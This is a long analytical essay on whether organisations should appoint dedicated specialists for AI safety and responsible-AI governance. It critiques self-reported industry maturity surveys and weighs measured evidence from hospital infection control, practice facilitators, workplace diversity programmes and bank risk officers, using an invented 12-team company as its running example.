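The scale's range is uncertain, because McKinsey's *Insights on responsible AI from the Global AI Trust Maturity Survey*, which covers the previous year's survey, describes it as running from 0 to 4. If the scale includes that extra level, governance alone could produce the whole 0.8.

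| Effect of having an owner, with five equal dimensions | Added to the score on a scale of 1 to 4 | Added to the score on a scale of 0 to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Governance goes from the lowest level to the highest | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Governance and agent governance both go from lowest to highest | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Governance and agent governance each rise by one level | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The first two rows are upper limits, reached only if every company without an owner is at the bottom and every company with one is at the top. The third row is easier to believe and accounts for half of the difference, but the true effect could be much smaller. McKinsey's 2026 article does not give the weights, but the previous survey divided its dimensions into 21 subdimensions. If ownership were one of 21 equally weighted items, it could add no more than 0.14 on the shorter scale or 0.19 on the longer one.

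McKinsey could clarify this by publishing the scores for each dimension separately. If companies with an owner also did better on data and technology, where an appointment earns no points directly, the built-in link would explain much less. The survey behind *Responsible AI in the Global Context* could also help, because the researchers define organisational and operational maturity separately. Operational maturity concerns safeguards in the systems themselves, such as reducing bias and testing how a model responds to attacks. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) reports that companies' organisational scores rose notably between 2024 and 2025 while their operational scores lagged behind. Comparing operational scores between companies with different owners would be more informative than McKinsey's comparison, although companies would still be describing themselves.

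A similar overlap affects a well-known survey result from software development. Google Cloud's DORA research programme surveys people who build and run software. In *Accelerate State of DevOps 2019*, it reported that respondents were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers if significant changes needed approval from an outside body, such as a change advisory board or a senior manager. But DORA judges performance largely by speed, including how often a team releases software and how long a change takes to reach users, and waiting for approval lengthens the second of these by definition. The result is therefore weak evidence against giving a central safety team a veto.

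DORA's more relevant finding is that there was no evidence linking formal outside approval to a lower rate of failed changes. Preventing failures is the main reason to require approval, so this should worry anyone who plans a committee that reviews paperwork before each release. It is weaker evidence against having a specialist test the product, because DORA counts a change as failed only if it degrades a service or needs an urgent repair, and an AI product can reveal private data while running normally. Companies may also introduce approval because they have had bad failures, which would hide any benefit. The answers may also be biased against approval, since many respondents have to wait for it and Google Cloud, which runs DORA, sells services to teams that want to release software quickly.

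### What else differs between the companies

Besides being larger and richer, companies with a dedicated team tend to be older, according to *The rise of AI accountability* (2026) from BSI, the British standards organisation. Among organisations less than five years old, 41 per cent had a dedicated person or team in charge of AI compliance, compared with 63 per cent of those established for more than ten years. The older organisations were also more likely to have an AI governance programme (28 per cent, compared with 11 per cent of the younger ones). BSI's footnote credits these figures to a Foundry survey of 911 IT leaders and business users. They look more like part of BSI's own survey of over 850 business leaders, which asked about governance programmes, so the footnote may be misnumbered.

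A company's age can make a dedicated team look useful even if the team has no effect. In an invented example, 41 of 100 young companies and 63 of 100 old ones have a dedicated team. Every old company scores 2.6 for maturity and every young one scores 2.0, whether or not it has a team. Companies with teams then average 2.36 and those without average 2.23, a difference of 0.13 that is due entirely to age.

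That is a small part of the gap McKinsey found, so age alone is unlikely to explain it. Money probably matters more. Stanford HAI reports that 41 per cent of companies with at least $30 billion in revenue expected to spend $25 million or more on responsible AI, while most companies with less than $1 billion in revenue expected to spend under $5 million. McKinsey found much higher maturity among organisations that spent $25 million or more. A company with that budget can hire specialists, train its engineers and buy testing tools in the same year.

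BSI's figures also show that having someone in charge of AI compliance can mean little. If 63 per cent of the older organisations had such a person and only 28 per cent had a governance programme, at least 35 per cent had the person without the programme. But the two questions may have meant different things to respondents, and a compliance officer may do useful work without anything called a programme.

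The order of events is also unclear. The *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (Fuelle and Sentinella, 2025) combines seven case studies with a spring 2024 survey of more than 670 people in 45 countries and territories. It was published by the IAPP, an association for privacy professionals, and Credo AI, which sells AI governance software. The report notes that companies that use AI are more likely to have a governance programme, but that the data do not show which came first. In the case studies, companies often had a written policy but no dedicated employees until they decided to make AI central to their strategy. They then hired people and rolled out training. On that account, a specialist team is a sign that the company has already become serious, and some of the improvement that follows would have happened anyway.

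Infosys' *Responsible AI (RAI) is not just desirable, but essential*, which draws on responses from 1,500 AI leaders, reports that companies with bigger responsible AI teams complete more AI projects successfully, with diminishing returns. But the number of projects may well determine the size of the team, since a company with 200 projects needs more reviewers than a company with 20. The report also measures successful deployments, which may or may not be safe. Infosys sells IT services and recommends that companies create a responsible AI office.

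BSI sees little evidence that any one governance model consistently outperforms the others, and Fuelle and Sentinella see no clear best practice on whether the people responsible should form a separate team or join a broader one. BSI's conclusion suits it commercially, since it offers training and support for an international AI management standard that companies can follow under any structure, but the conclusion is still a fair description of the published surveys.

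### One person answers for the company

When a survey has one respondent per company, the result depends heavily on who answers. If McKinsey had surveyed the 12-team company, the email might have gone to Dana, who would name herself as the owner and rate the governance she designed. An engineer in the coding-assistant team might never have seen the policy. The chief executive might know the policy exists and assume everyone follows it. All three could answer honestly and give the company very different scores.

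A subtler problem arises when the same person answers both of the questions being compared. PwC asked respondents what stage of development their company had reached and how effective its practices were. Of those who chose the "strategic" stage, 78 per cent said that the company was very effective at defining and communicating its priorities for responsible AI, compared with 35 per cent of those who chose the less advanced "training" stage. PwC concludes that companies report stronger governance as their programmes mature. That may be true, but respondents who think well of their company will tend to give the better answer to both questions. The groups were also small, with 86 and 65 people.

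Researchers call this same-source correlation, and it can be large. Imagine 100 companies with equally good safety practices. Fifty have an optimistic respondent, who rates the company at 2.6, and 50 have a pessimistic one, who rates it at 1.8. Forty-five of the optimists say their company has a clear owner for responsible AI, but only 25 of the pessimists do. The 70 companies that report an owner will average 2.31, and the other 30 will average 1.93. That is a gap of nearly 0.4 between groups whose practices are equally good, and a larger sample would make it look more certain. One remedy is to ask one person who the owner is and a different person, preferably outside the company, how well the work is going.

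People may also be judging the value of their own jobs. Prosci, a company that sells training and certification in change management, has surveyed practitioners for many years for its *Best Practices in Change Management* reports. Respondents regularly name dedicated change management resources among the main contributors to a successful change. They have seen many projects and may be right, but much of the sample works in change management, and Prosci has a commercial interest in the finding. A survey of the engineers whose routines had to change might produce a different list. The same caution applies when responsible AI staff report that companies need more people in their role.

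### Checks against records and outside ratings

PwC runs one of these surveys, but Ilana Golbin Blumenfeld, who leads its responsible AI work, told Tech Brew (2024) that companies tend to overestimate their progress and that the survey numbers "don't always match our experiences in working with organizations directly". Consultants have a reason to tell companies they are doing worse than they think, so her remark needs independent support.

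*Are You Overestimating Your Responsible AI Maturity?*, by Mills, Duranton and colleagues, reports a survey by the consulting firm BCG of senior executives at 1,034 organisations, each with at least 2,000 employees and $500 million in revenue. Thirty-five per cent said that their company had fully implemented a responsible AI programme. BCG compared this overall judgement with the same executives' answers to 21 more specific questions and concluded that about 55 per cent of all the organisations were less advanced than their executives believed. Among organisations whose executives claimed full implementation, the figure was 54 per cent.

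However, BCG compared one set of self-reported answers with another, without inspecting any records, and used its own method to decide which answers counted as overestimates. Its analysts sorted the organisations into four groups by how similar their 21 answers were, and 21 per cent landed in the top group. If full implementation meant belonging to that group, its size alone meant that at least 14 of the 35 percentage points had to be overestimates. The result does suggest that people give a more modest picture when the questions are specific, but it doesn't show whether the specific answers were accurate.

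The prospect of an inspection may have a similar effect. In Grant Thornton's (2026) survey, 78 per cent of executives lacked strong confidence that their company could pass an independent audit of its AI governance within 90 days. PwC's respondents had seemed more confident a few months earlier, when 61 per cent placed their companies in the two most advanced stages. The surveys used different samples and questions, and an executive with a good programme may still doubt that its paperwork is ready for an auditor.

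Researchers can check self-reported answers in medicine because hospitals keep records of what clinicians do. In *Evidence of self-report bias in assessing adherence to guidelines* (1999), Adams, Soumerai and colleagues found 326 studies of whether clinicians followed practice guidelines. Only ten included both the clinicians' own account and an objective measure, such as medical records. In 87 per cent of the 37 comparisons drawn from those ten studies, clinicians reported following the guideline more often than the objective measure showed, and the median overestimate was 27 percentage points.

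The parallel with AI is reasonably close, because following a guideline and running a safety evaluation are both things that busy professionals know they ought to do and may skip under pressure. Clinicians could have overstated how often they followed guidelines without lying, since someone who follows a rule on most days may remember always following it. But there are only ten studies, all from before 1997, and nobody knows whether AI engineers would overstate their work by more or by less. Subtracting 27 points from a company's answers would therefore give a false impression of precision.

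When choosing between arrangements, the size of the overstatement matters less than whether it is the same for both. Suppose that building teams with a dedicated specialist report testing 90 per cent of their releases and that teams on their own report 80. If both overstate by 27 points, the real figures are 63 and 53, and the difference is still 10. If the teams with a specialist know that she keeps a log, they may overstate by only 5 points, which makes the real figures 85 and 53. If the specialist fills in the survey herself and her job depends on the result, teams with a specialist could overstate by more than the others, and their advantage could vanish. We cannot tell from the studies in the medical review which of these is likely in an AI company.

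Self-ratings can be uninformative as well as inflated. In the World Management Survey, which the economists Nicholas Bloom and John Van Reenen helped to found, trained interviewers ask managers open questions by telephone, such as how the firm tracks its production, and score 18 management practices from 1 to 5. The managers do not know they are being scored, and the interviewers have no information about the firm's financial results. At the end, each manager rates the firm's management from 1 to 10, excluding themselves. The typical answer is around 7, well above the midpoint, and these ratings have almost no relation to the interviewers' scores or to the firm's productivity.

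The managers' own ratings mostly failed to preserve the ranking of firms, which makes them a poor basis for comparison. The ranking would have survived if every manager had added the same two points. The managers were judging management in general, which is vaguer than whether a team ran a test last month, so the finding applies more strongly to maturity ratings than to answers about particular events. It also shows that an interview can produce useful measurements if the respondent gives a description and somebody else scores it. In the 12-team company, an interviewer could ask each engineer to describe the last evaluation from start to finish and then score the description against a fixed list. This would reveal more than asking whether the team takes safety seriously.

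### Why a lower incident count can be bad news

Surveys disagree widely about how common AI incidents are, even though incidents seem a more objective measure than maturity. In McKinsey's survey, 8 per cent of organisations reported an AI incident for 2024. Infosys reports that 95 per cent of the companies it surveyed had experienced one in the past two years. Accenture and Stanford researchers surveyed 1,500 organisations with revenues of at least $500 million in January and February 2025. Over two years, 56 per cent of them reported adversarial attacks and 51 per cent reported unintended decisions by an AI system. Stanford HAI publishes these figures in the same report as McKinsey's.

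Much of the disagreement probably comes from different definitions of an incident. The incident figures that Stanford HAI takes from McKinsey's survey use the OECD's definition, which requires actual harm, such as injury, a breach of rights or damage to property. Infosys includes failures to comply with regulations. An attempted attack that did no damage might count in one survey and not in another, and a company could go from reporting incidents to reporting none by changing the definition in its reporting form.

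A more serious problem is that a dedicated team is likely to change the share of incidents a company notices. Suppose a company without a dedicated team has 10 incidents a year and notices 40 per cent of them, so it reports 4. A similar company hires a team that cuts incidents to 6 a year and improves monitoring so that the company notices 80 per cent. It then reports 4.8 a year, more than the first company, even though it has fewer incidents.

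| | Actual incidents | Share detected | Reported incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| No dedicated team | 10 | 40% | 4 |
| Dedicated team | 6 | 80% | 4.8 |

The second company has prevented four in ten incidents, but its reported count is 20 per cent higher than the first company's. An executive who rewards low counts would therefore reward the wrong company. The team will look worse than the alternative whenever it detects more than two thirds of its 6 incidents, because it will then report more than 4. The easiest way for the team to avoid this would be to search less thoroughly for incidents.

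A company can also mistake a fall in reported incidents for an improvement in safety. If it abolishes its dedicated team and hands incident reporting to engineers who have no time for it, reported incidents may fall within months while actual incidents rise. To interpret a rise or fall in reports, the company would need some estimate of how many incidents it misses. Records that its own staff do not control are a better source for that estimate than another survey.

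McKinsey's figures on incidents are open to the same doubts. Among organisations that reported any incidents, the share with three to five rose from 30 per cent in the first survey to 50 per cent in the second, while the share that rated their response as "excellent" fell from 28 per cent to 18. McKinsey takes the fall as a sign that preparedness is not keeping up with more complex systems. It might equally mean that companies have started to find more incidents and to judge themselves more strictly. Also, only about 40 organisations in the second survey (8 per cent of roughly 500) reported incidents, so the 18 per cent represents about seven of them.

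### What to ask people

Self-report works best for things that people know directly and that no record contains, such as the obstacles they notice. In McKinsey's second survey, 59 per cent of respondents said that gaps in knowledge and training held back responsible AI, up from 51 per cent in the first. Fuelle and Sentinella found that 37 per cent of respondents complained of too few resources for their governance work, while only 15 per cent said that their AI governance team was siloed. Isolation comes up often in interviews with responsible AI staff, but this broader group mentioned lack of resources more than twice as often. In the same survey, 61 per cent said that they had no tangible measures of AI governance to report, and people without such measures are unlikely to give an accurate maturity score.

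Repeating the same question can also reveal a change if the sample and wording stay the same. Stanford HAI reports that the share of organisations without a primary owner for AI governance fell from 9 per cent to 5 per cent between the two surveys, while AI-specific roles rose from 14 per cent to 17 per cent. Companies have probably become more willing to name an owner, though the second survey had about 250 fewer respondents, who may have come from a different mix of companies. The rise in the average maturity score from 2.0 to 2.3 is harder to interpret because McKinsey added agent governance to the score between the surveys.

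Adams and colleagues similarly thought that self-reports could help show whether clinicians knew the guidelines, but that researchers should not rely on them alone to establish whether clinicians followed them. A company can use the same distinction. If an engineer says she always runs the safety evaluation, that is weak evidence that she does, but if she says she has never heard of it, that is strong evidence of a problem, because she has little reason to make that up.

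The most useful survey for the 12-team company might be a single question that every engineer and product manager answers separately and anonymously: "If you found a serious fault two days before a release, who could stop the release?" If they give five different names, the company has a problem, whatever its policy is. The company doesn't need to check the answers against a record, because it wants to measure the confusion among its staff.

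## Measured results from hospitals, employers and banks

Hospitals, employers and banks have all had to decide whether to give a neglected task to a specialist, and their records show what happened afterwards. Measures such as infection rates and bank losses are useful because they do not depend on how the person in charge rates the work. Clinicians, for example, tend to overstate how often they follow guidelines. None of the studies in this section concerns AI, but they can show whether results changed after a specialist was appointed, and how much of the change might have come from the money, authority or monitoring that accompanied the appointment.

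### Help for busy doctors

Family doctors often know what a clinical guideline recommends but don't follow it because their daily routine makes that hard. A practice facilitator helps them change that routine. According to *A real-world stepped wedge cluster randomized trial of practice facilitation*, the facilitator is often a trained nurse with management experience who comes from outside the practice. The facilitator looks for weak points, sets goals with the staff and supplies tools. The practice's own staff still treat the patients, so the arrangement is closer to a hybrid than to a dedicated team that does all the work.

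In 2012, Baskerville and colleagues pooled 23 studies that compared primary care practices with and without a facilitator. Twenty were randomised trials, in which chance decides which practices get a facilitator. *Achieving change in primary care*, a review of reviews, gives the overall effect as 0.56 standard deviations, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.43 to 0.68. A standard deviation is a measure of how much results usually vary. If results follow a bell curve, the average practice with a facilitator did better than about 71 per cent of those without one.

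The same review of reviews reports that practices with a facilitator were 2.76 times more likely to adopt guidelines (interval 2.18 to 3.43). This figure almost certainly refers to odds, because a standard formula for converting effect sizes to odds ratios, which multiplies by π/√3 (about 1.81) and takes the exponential, turns 0.56, 0.43 and 0.68 into 2.76, 2.18 and 3.43. The share of practices adopting a guideline would therefore rise by less than the figure suggests. If 40 per cent would have followed it anyway, a facilitator would raise the share to about 65 per cent, which is 1.6 times as many.

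Random assignment rules out the possibility that the results only reflect better practices asking for help, but it doesn't show which part of the help worked. *Enabling Continuous Quality Improvement in Practice* reports that the facilitators in all 23 studies used audit and feedback, which means measuring what a practice does and showing the staff the result. The pooled figure therefore can't separate the effect of having a facilitator from the effect of audit and feedback. There were also some signs of publication bias. If researchers left disappointing trials unpublished, the true effect is smaller than 0.56.

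Facilitators achieved more when they tailored their help to the practice, and when they gave it more often or for longer. The second finding implies a limit on how many practices one person can serve. A facilitator with 20 working days a month can give ten practices two days each or 40 practices half a day each, and the effect on each should shrink as the number grows. At the 12-team company, Dana would have less than two days a month for each team. That might be enough to coach an engineer through the tests, but it would leave little time for a team in trouble.

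Results vary considerably between trials. *Interventions to improve adherence to clinical practice guidelines when treating cardiovascular disease* describes a 2012 American trial of 591 patients with high blood pressure. For three months, an outreach coordinator alerted patients and clinicians to readings above target, arranged clinic visits and sent electronic prompts. The patients' systolic pressure, the higher of the two numbers in a reading, fell by 10.1 points. It fell by 9.1 in the control group, which received usual care, and chance could easily explain the difference (p = 0.50). Without a control group, the coordinator would have appeared to lower patients' pressure by ten points. A large randomised trial in Vietnam, in which trained lay workers facilitated community groups, had a more encouraging result. After three years, deaths among newborn babies had fallen significantly, which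 is a much harder outcome than whether doctors followed a guideline.

Most of these trials compare a facilitator with no facilitator. *Improving chronic disease prevention and screening in primary care* comes closer to comparing two arrangements. One form of help was aimed at the practice as a whole. The other used a "Prevention Practitioner", a member of the practice's own staff who was trained to hold separate visits with patients to plan their prevention and screening. The practitioner improved prevention and screening by 32.5 per cent compared with the control group, while the researchers found no benefit from the practice-wide help. On Baskerville and colleagues' scale, the effects were 1.45 for the practitioner and 0.36 for the practice-wide help.

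This is encouraging for companies that want a local safety lead, meaning a member of a team that builds AI who has the training and time to run safety practices there. However, the practitioner did much of the work that the trial counted, so the result partly shows that people get more done when they have time set aside for it. The researchers also suspected that seven months was too short for changes in a medical practice's routine to reach its patients, and that the help for practices was not tailored or intensive enough.

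### The nurse in the infection programme

The best-known evidence for a dedicated safety post comes from hospitals. The Study on the Efficacy of Nosocomial Infection Control, which Haley and colleagues reported in 1985, examined how far American hospitals monitored and controlled the infections that patients catch during a stay. Hospitals that combined monitoring with other control work had fewer urinary, surgical wound and blood infections, according to *A review of health system infection control measures in developing countries*. An infection control nurse had to supervise the programme, together with a specially trained physician or a microbiologist interested in infection control. Staff looked for infections during ward rounds, analysed the rates and used them in decisions.

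People usually quote the figure that hospitals could prevent 32 per cent of infections. *Incidence of healthcare-associated infections in a tertiary hospital in Beijing, China* states that this would require all hospitals to run effective monitoring and control programmes. The figure is therefore a projection for the whole programme, not the effect of hiring a nurse. Few hospitals had every part in place, so the projection depends heavily on data from those few.

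Haley and colleagues also did not assign programmes at random. A hospital that paid for a nurse, a trained physician and regular analysis may already have had cleaner wards and more careful surgeons, and adjusting for known differences does not remove unknown ones. The direction of the finding is still easy to believe, because each step from finding an infection to changing a procedure is visible. Specialists at the CDC, the American public health agency, later took a similar view. In *Feeding back surveillance data to prevent hospital-acquired infections*, Gaynes, Richards and colleagues (2001) list enough trained infection control staff as one of several critical elements, along with standard definitions, rates that allow for how ill the patients are, and a link between those rates and prevention. The list is based on expert judgement and does not measure the nurse's separate contribution.

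### Making someone responsible, or training everyone

Companies often respond to a neglected goal by training their managers. *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly, 2006) compared this with making particular people responsible for the goal, using data from 708 private workplaces in the United States between 1971 and 2002. The outcome data came from annual forms on which employers must tell the federal government how many people of each sex and race hold each broad type of job. A telephone survey of the same workplaces showed when they had adopted each of seven diversity programmes.

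The researchers compared each workplace before and after it adopted a programme, allowing for changes common to all workplaces in a given year. They reported changes in each group's odds, meaning its share of managers divided by everyone else's share. The table shows three sets of their estimates converted to percentages, with 95 per cent intervals calculated from their standard errors.

| Programme | White women | Black women | Black men |
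|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time diversity staff | +11% (4 to 19) | +13% (7 to 19) | +14% (7 to 21) |
| Diversity committee | +19% (13 to 26) | +27% (22 to 34) | +12% (7 to 18) |
| Training for managers | 0% (−4 to +4) | −6% (−10 to −3) | +3% (−1 to +7) |

These changes are small in absolute terms. Full-time staff raised the estimated share of managers who were black men from 2.1 to 2.4 per cent, and the share who were white women from 15.7 to 17.1 per cent. But only 11 per cent of the workplaces had such staff by 2002, whereas 39 per cent had the training, which did not help white women and seems to have harmed black women's prospects.

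The committees did at least as well as the full-time staff, and for black women their advantage is probably too large to be chance. Each committee brought together people from different departments who already had other jobs, and it needed no extra staff. The result supports making somebody responsible, whether a specialist or a group of existing employees, and counts against relying on training alone. It does not show that dedicated teams work better than shared responsibility, because a committee of this kind is a form of shared responsibility.

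Training worked better where someone was responsible. Kalev and colleagues combined full-time staff, committees and affirmative action plans (written plans with yearly goals and an officer in charge) into one measure of whether a workplace had assigned responsibility. In workplaces that had, training had a significantly better effect for white women, and mentoring did much more for black women. At the 12-team company, this would mean a course on safety evaluations achieves more if someone later checks whether the engineers use what they learned.

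The main problem with this reading is that something else may have changed at the same time as the appointment. For example, a new chief executive who cared about diversity might have hired a specialist and promoted more women in the same year. The researchers looked for changes that had begun two or three years before a programme, and they repeated the analysis on workplaces that eventually adopted it. Neither check altered the results much, but neither can rule out this kind of coincidence. The survey also relied on human resources managers to date programmes from decades earlier, though the main results held when the researchers used only the years from 1990 onwards. Full-time staff were rare, however, and were in place in only about 4.5 per cent of the yearly observations, or roughly 730 out of 16,265.

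An earlier study by Edelman and Petterson, which Kalev and colleagues discuss, found that equal opportunity departments did not increase diversity on their own, but that they expanded recruitment programmes, which did. Kalev and colleagues controlled for targeted recruitment and still found that full-time staff had an effect, so the two studies disagree about how much specialists add beyond the programmes they run.

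Outside inspection also mattered. Holding a government contract made an employer subject to affirmative action rules, but this alone had no positive effect. After federal officials reviewed an employer's compliance, the odds of a manager being a white woman or a black man rose by about 8 per cent. This fits the view that a rule has more effect when someone outside the organisation checks compliance.

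### Risk officers in banks

Banks earn money by taking risks, so a specialist who limits risk may also limit profit. Dana would be in a similar position if she delayed a release, whereas an infection control nurse seldom threatens her hospital's main source of income.

Ellul and Yerramilli (2010), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, rated the strength and independence of risk management at 74 American bank holding companies, the firms that own banks. Their index combines six characteristics of the chief risk officer and the board's risk committee, including the committee members' financial experience. The version later published in the *Journal of Finance* covers 1995 to 2010. Banks with a higher score before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans during it and lower tail risk, which is the average loss to shareholders on the worst 5 per cent of trading days in a year. Over the whole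 period, a higher score in one year was also associated with lower tail risk in the next.

Strong risk functions may have restrained these banks. Alternatively, cautious directors may have both made conservative loans and given the risk officer a high rank, in which case promoting the risk officer at a reckless bank would change little. Ellul and Yerramilli tried to address this by predicting each bank's score from changes at similar banks. That helps only if those changes have no other connection with the bank's risk, which is hard to guarantee when banks copy one another's investments as well as their organisational structure.

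Another study of the same period points the other way. In *The Hazards of Expert Control* (2017), Kim Pernell, Jiwook Jung and Frank Dobbin examined banks' holdings of derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as a loan or a currency. After a series of scandals, new federal rules in the early 2000s encouraged banks to make their risk experts executives. Among the 157 largest banks, those with a chief risk officer used substantially more of the riskiest kinds of derivatives, according to the University of Toronto, where Pernell works. They did not use more of the traditional kinds, such as futures. JP Morgan's holdings of credit derivatives grew more than twentyfold between 2002, when it promoted a chief risk officer, and 2008.

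The JP Morgan figure proves little alone, because one bank's growth cannot show what it would have done without the officer. The comparison between banks is more informative, and the contrast between risky and traditional derivatives suggests that these banks were not just expanding everything. But banks may have hired risk officers because they already planned to buy complicated derivatives and needed someone who understood them. *CROs mean more debt, says study* describes Robert Hoyt and André Liebenberg's analysis of 26 American companies, which suggests that a new risk officer may be a sign of weakness.

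Researchers can study appointments required by law to remove the effect of a bank's own reasons for appointing someone. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required listed American banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee on the board, and those with at least $50 billion to have a chief risk officer as well. In *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk*, Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues (2019) used data on 94 banks from 2005 to 2015 to compare banks that the law forced to change with banks that already complied. They also compared banks just above each threshold with banks just below it.

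Neither method showed that a committee or a risk officer reduced risk, which the researchers measured by the volatility of the bank's shares and by tail risk. The first method gave weak evidence that a risk officer increased risk. Risk fell after the law passed, so a bank that compared only its own figures from before and after might have credited its new officer. But the law's many other rules, such as stress tests, may explain the fall.

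This working paper by Balasubramanyan and colleagues provides the clearest evidence on what appointing a risk officer achieves by itself, though its sample is fairly small. Only some of the 94 banks were near a threshold and had to make an appointment, so the researchers could have missed a modest benefit. The banks that waited until the law required a risk officer were probably the least willing to listen to one, and the researchers think some may have treated the requirement as a nuisance. They also point out that a bank may take more risk because it trusts its new oversight, which need not be a mistake if the bank had been too cautious before.

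Much of the disagreement between the bank studies comes from how they defined a risk officer. Ellul and Yerramilli defined the role broadly, including chief credit officers and chief compliance officers with company-wide responsibilities, and by 2008 every bank in their sample had someone who qualified. Their results for the crisis therefore reflect how strong the risk function was, not whether a bank had one. Balasubramanyan and colleagues counted only executives with the word "risk" in their title, and tested the effect of having one. The results may differ because a risk officer helps only when the post is strong.

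That explanation doesn't fully account for the findings of Pernell and colleagues, because the banks they studied had made their risk officers more powerful. Authority helps only if the person who holds it wants to reduce the danger. In a later study of the controls themselves, *Internal control quality and bank risk-taking and performance*, Baugh, Ege and Yust found that banks which disclosed a serious weakness in their internal controls between 2005 and 2017 later took more risk and performed worse. They were more likely to have large losses and less likely to have large gains. This is again a correlation, but it suggests considering both whether the controls work and who is in charge of them.

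### How a specialist can make a company less careful

Pernell and colleagues give two explanations for their result. The first is that risk managers shifted their aim from limiting losses to increasing profits. They had gained influence in the 1980s by helping banks through crises, but lost it in the 1990s when the economy was booming. They responded by offering to maximise "risk-adjusted returns", the profit a bank makes for each unit of risk it takes.

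The risk officer's goal of a high ratio of profit to risk puts no limit on the total risk. Suppose a derivative has an expected profit of $3 million and typically gains or loses $2 million around that figure, which gives a ratio of 1.5. If the bank buys ten times as much, the expected profit is $30 million and the typical swing is $20 million. The ratio is still 1.5, but a bad year could now cost ten times as much. The ratio also depends on an estimate of the risk, and such estimates are least reliable for new and untested products.

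A safety team can drift in the same way. If the 12-team company judges Dana by how many products she helps release within an agreed level of risk, she has a reason to approve more products and to prefer tests they are likely to pass.

The second explanation is that creating a senior post for managing risk changed how a bank's other managers behaved. They may have concluded that someone was already dealing with the problem and become less careful themselves. Pernell and colleagues relate this to moral licensing, the psychological tendency of people who have done something good to feel freer to behave less well afterwards. Once the bank had made the appointment, its managers could feel that they had done their part. Interviewees in AI companies similarly said that product teams treated ethics work as somebody else's problem.

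The evidence for this second explanation is indirect, because records of derivatives show what banks bought but not whether their managers had stopped worrying. The figures would have been much the same if risk officers had recommended the purchases. The Canadian case is also hard to reconcile with this explanation, as Pernell acknowledges. Many Canadian banks appointed chief risk officers too, yet they had far less trouble with derivatives. If the appointment alone made managers careless, Canadian managers should have become careless as well. She suggests that Canadian risk officers may have had different aims, or that chief executives and investors controlled them better.

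The results on workplace diversity also count against a general rule that managers stop trying once somebody else is responsible. Training and mentoring worked better in workplaces where somebody had been made responsible for diversity. That analysis counted committees and written plans as forms of responsibility, so it does not isolate the effect of full-time specialists. It does suggest that appointing a specialist can make other people more careful when the specialist follows up on what they do.

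The amount of carelessness needed to cancel out a specialist's benefit depends on how much of the work the specialist covers. In an invented example, the products of a company's 12 teams contain a total of 100 serious faults a year, spread evenly between the teams. The engineers catch 60, and 40 reach customers. The company then hires Dana, a specialist who catches half of the faults that the engineers miss in any product she checks.

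| Faults the engineers catch after Dana arrives | Reach customers if she checks all 12 products | Reach customers if she checks only 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 20 | 32 |
| 50 | 25 | 40 |
| 40 | 30 | 48 |
| 20 | 40 | 63 |

If Dana checks every product, the number of faults the engineers catch would have to fall from 60 to 20 before the company was back where it started. If she has time for only five products but engineers in all 12 teams relax, a fall from 60 to 50 is enough to cancel out her contribution. An understaffed specialist who everyone thinks is checking everything may therefore be worse than none. The example assumes that Dana is no better at catching the faults the engineers start to miss than the ones they already missed. If the engineers mostly start missing easy faults, she will catch more of them and the damage will be smaller.

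### Separating the post from what comes with it

None of these studies compares two similar groups of organisations with the same budget, authority and monitoring, where only one group was given a specialist. Some come closer to this comparison than others.

| Evidence | What came with the post | What it can isolate |
|---|---|---|
| Haley and colleagues, hospitals | Monitoring, feedback, training, a trained physician and enough staff for the beds | The whole programme, without random assignment |
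| Baskerville and colleagues, family doctors | Audit and feedback in every study, and often reminders or goal setting | The facilitator's whole package, mostly with random assignment |
| *Improving chronic disease prevention and screening in primary care* | Training and separate visits with patients | A trained insider with protected time, with random assignment |
| Kalev and colleagues, employers | An unknown amount of money and authority | Full-time staff as distinct from committees, training and recruitment |
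| Ellul and Yerramilli, banks | Rank, and an experienced board committee | The strength of the whole risk function |
| Pernell and colleagues, banks | Executive rank, and a mandate to raise returns | The presence of a risk officer, at banks that chose to have one |
| Balasubramanyan and colleagues, banks | A compulsory board committee, and direct access to the chief executive | The presence of a risk officer, at banks that had to appoint one |

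The positive results in medicine come from packages in which someone measured the work and told the staff how they were doing, while the least encouraging results come from bank studies that looked only at whether a post existed. This pattern suggests that measurement and follow-up account for much of what specialists achieve. It cannot prove this, because the fields also differ in what the specialists asked people to do, and at what cost.

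Kalev and colleagues come closest to separating the effect of a dedicated post from that of other measures, because their analysis accounts for the other programmes each workplace had. But they recorded only whether a workplace had full-time staff, not the size of the budget or whether the specialist had access to the chief executive. A government order on affirmative action required contractors to give the person in charge authority, resources and access to top management, so employers who followed it introduced the post together with all three.

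The evidence on hiring Dana alone is poor. The 12-team company would be closer to what worked in medicine if it also recorded every release, sent the results to the teams and gave her direct access to the chief executive.

### Conditions for carrying the results over to AI companies

Facilitators helped doctors adopt guidelines that already had evidence behind them. The benefit of getting more people to follow a practice depends on how well the practice works. For example, a specialist might raise the share of releases that go through a safety evaluation from 40 to 65 per cent. If the evaluation and the repairs that follow it prevent 30 per cent of the serious incidents that a release would otherwise cause, the company will prevent 19.5 per cent of all such incidents instead of 12 per cent. If they prevent only 2 per cent, the company's total will rise from 0.8 to 1.3 per cent, a change customers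 will hardly notice.

Some AI safety practices are reasonably similar to clinical guidelines. For example, a test for whether a product reveals private data looks for a fault that engineers can recognise, reproduce and often repair. Dangers that nobody yet knows how to test for need research first, and trials of practice facilitators provide no evidence about how to organise that research. A company that hires someone to spread an unproven test may get high attendance without any improvement in safety.

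People also have to be able to count the outcome in the same way before and after the appointment, and in different teams. This is possible for hospital infections because Gaynes and colleagues, among others, worked out standard definitions and ways to allow for differences between patients. The 12-team company would need an equivalent, such as counting confirmed leaks of private data per million conversations and comparing products that handle similar information. A product for doctors will handle more private data than one that writes birthday cards, so comparing their raw numbers would be misleading.

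Rare disasters are much harder to measure than common faults. Banks with weak risk functions had low losses in good years, which could have seemed reassuring, but a crisis then exposed how vulnerable they were. Similarly, an AI company shouldn't assume that an arrangement that reduces common faults also protects against the most serious ones.

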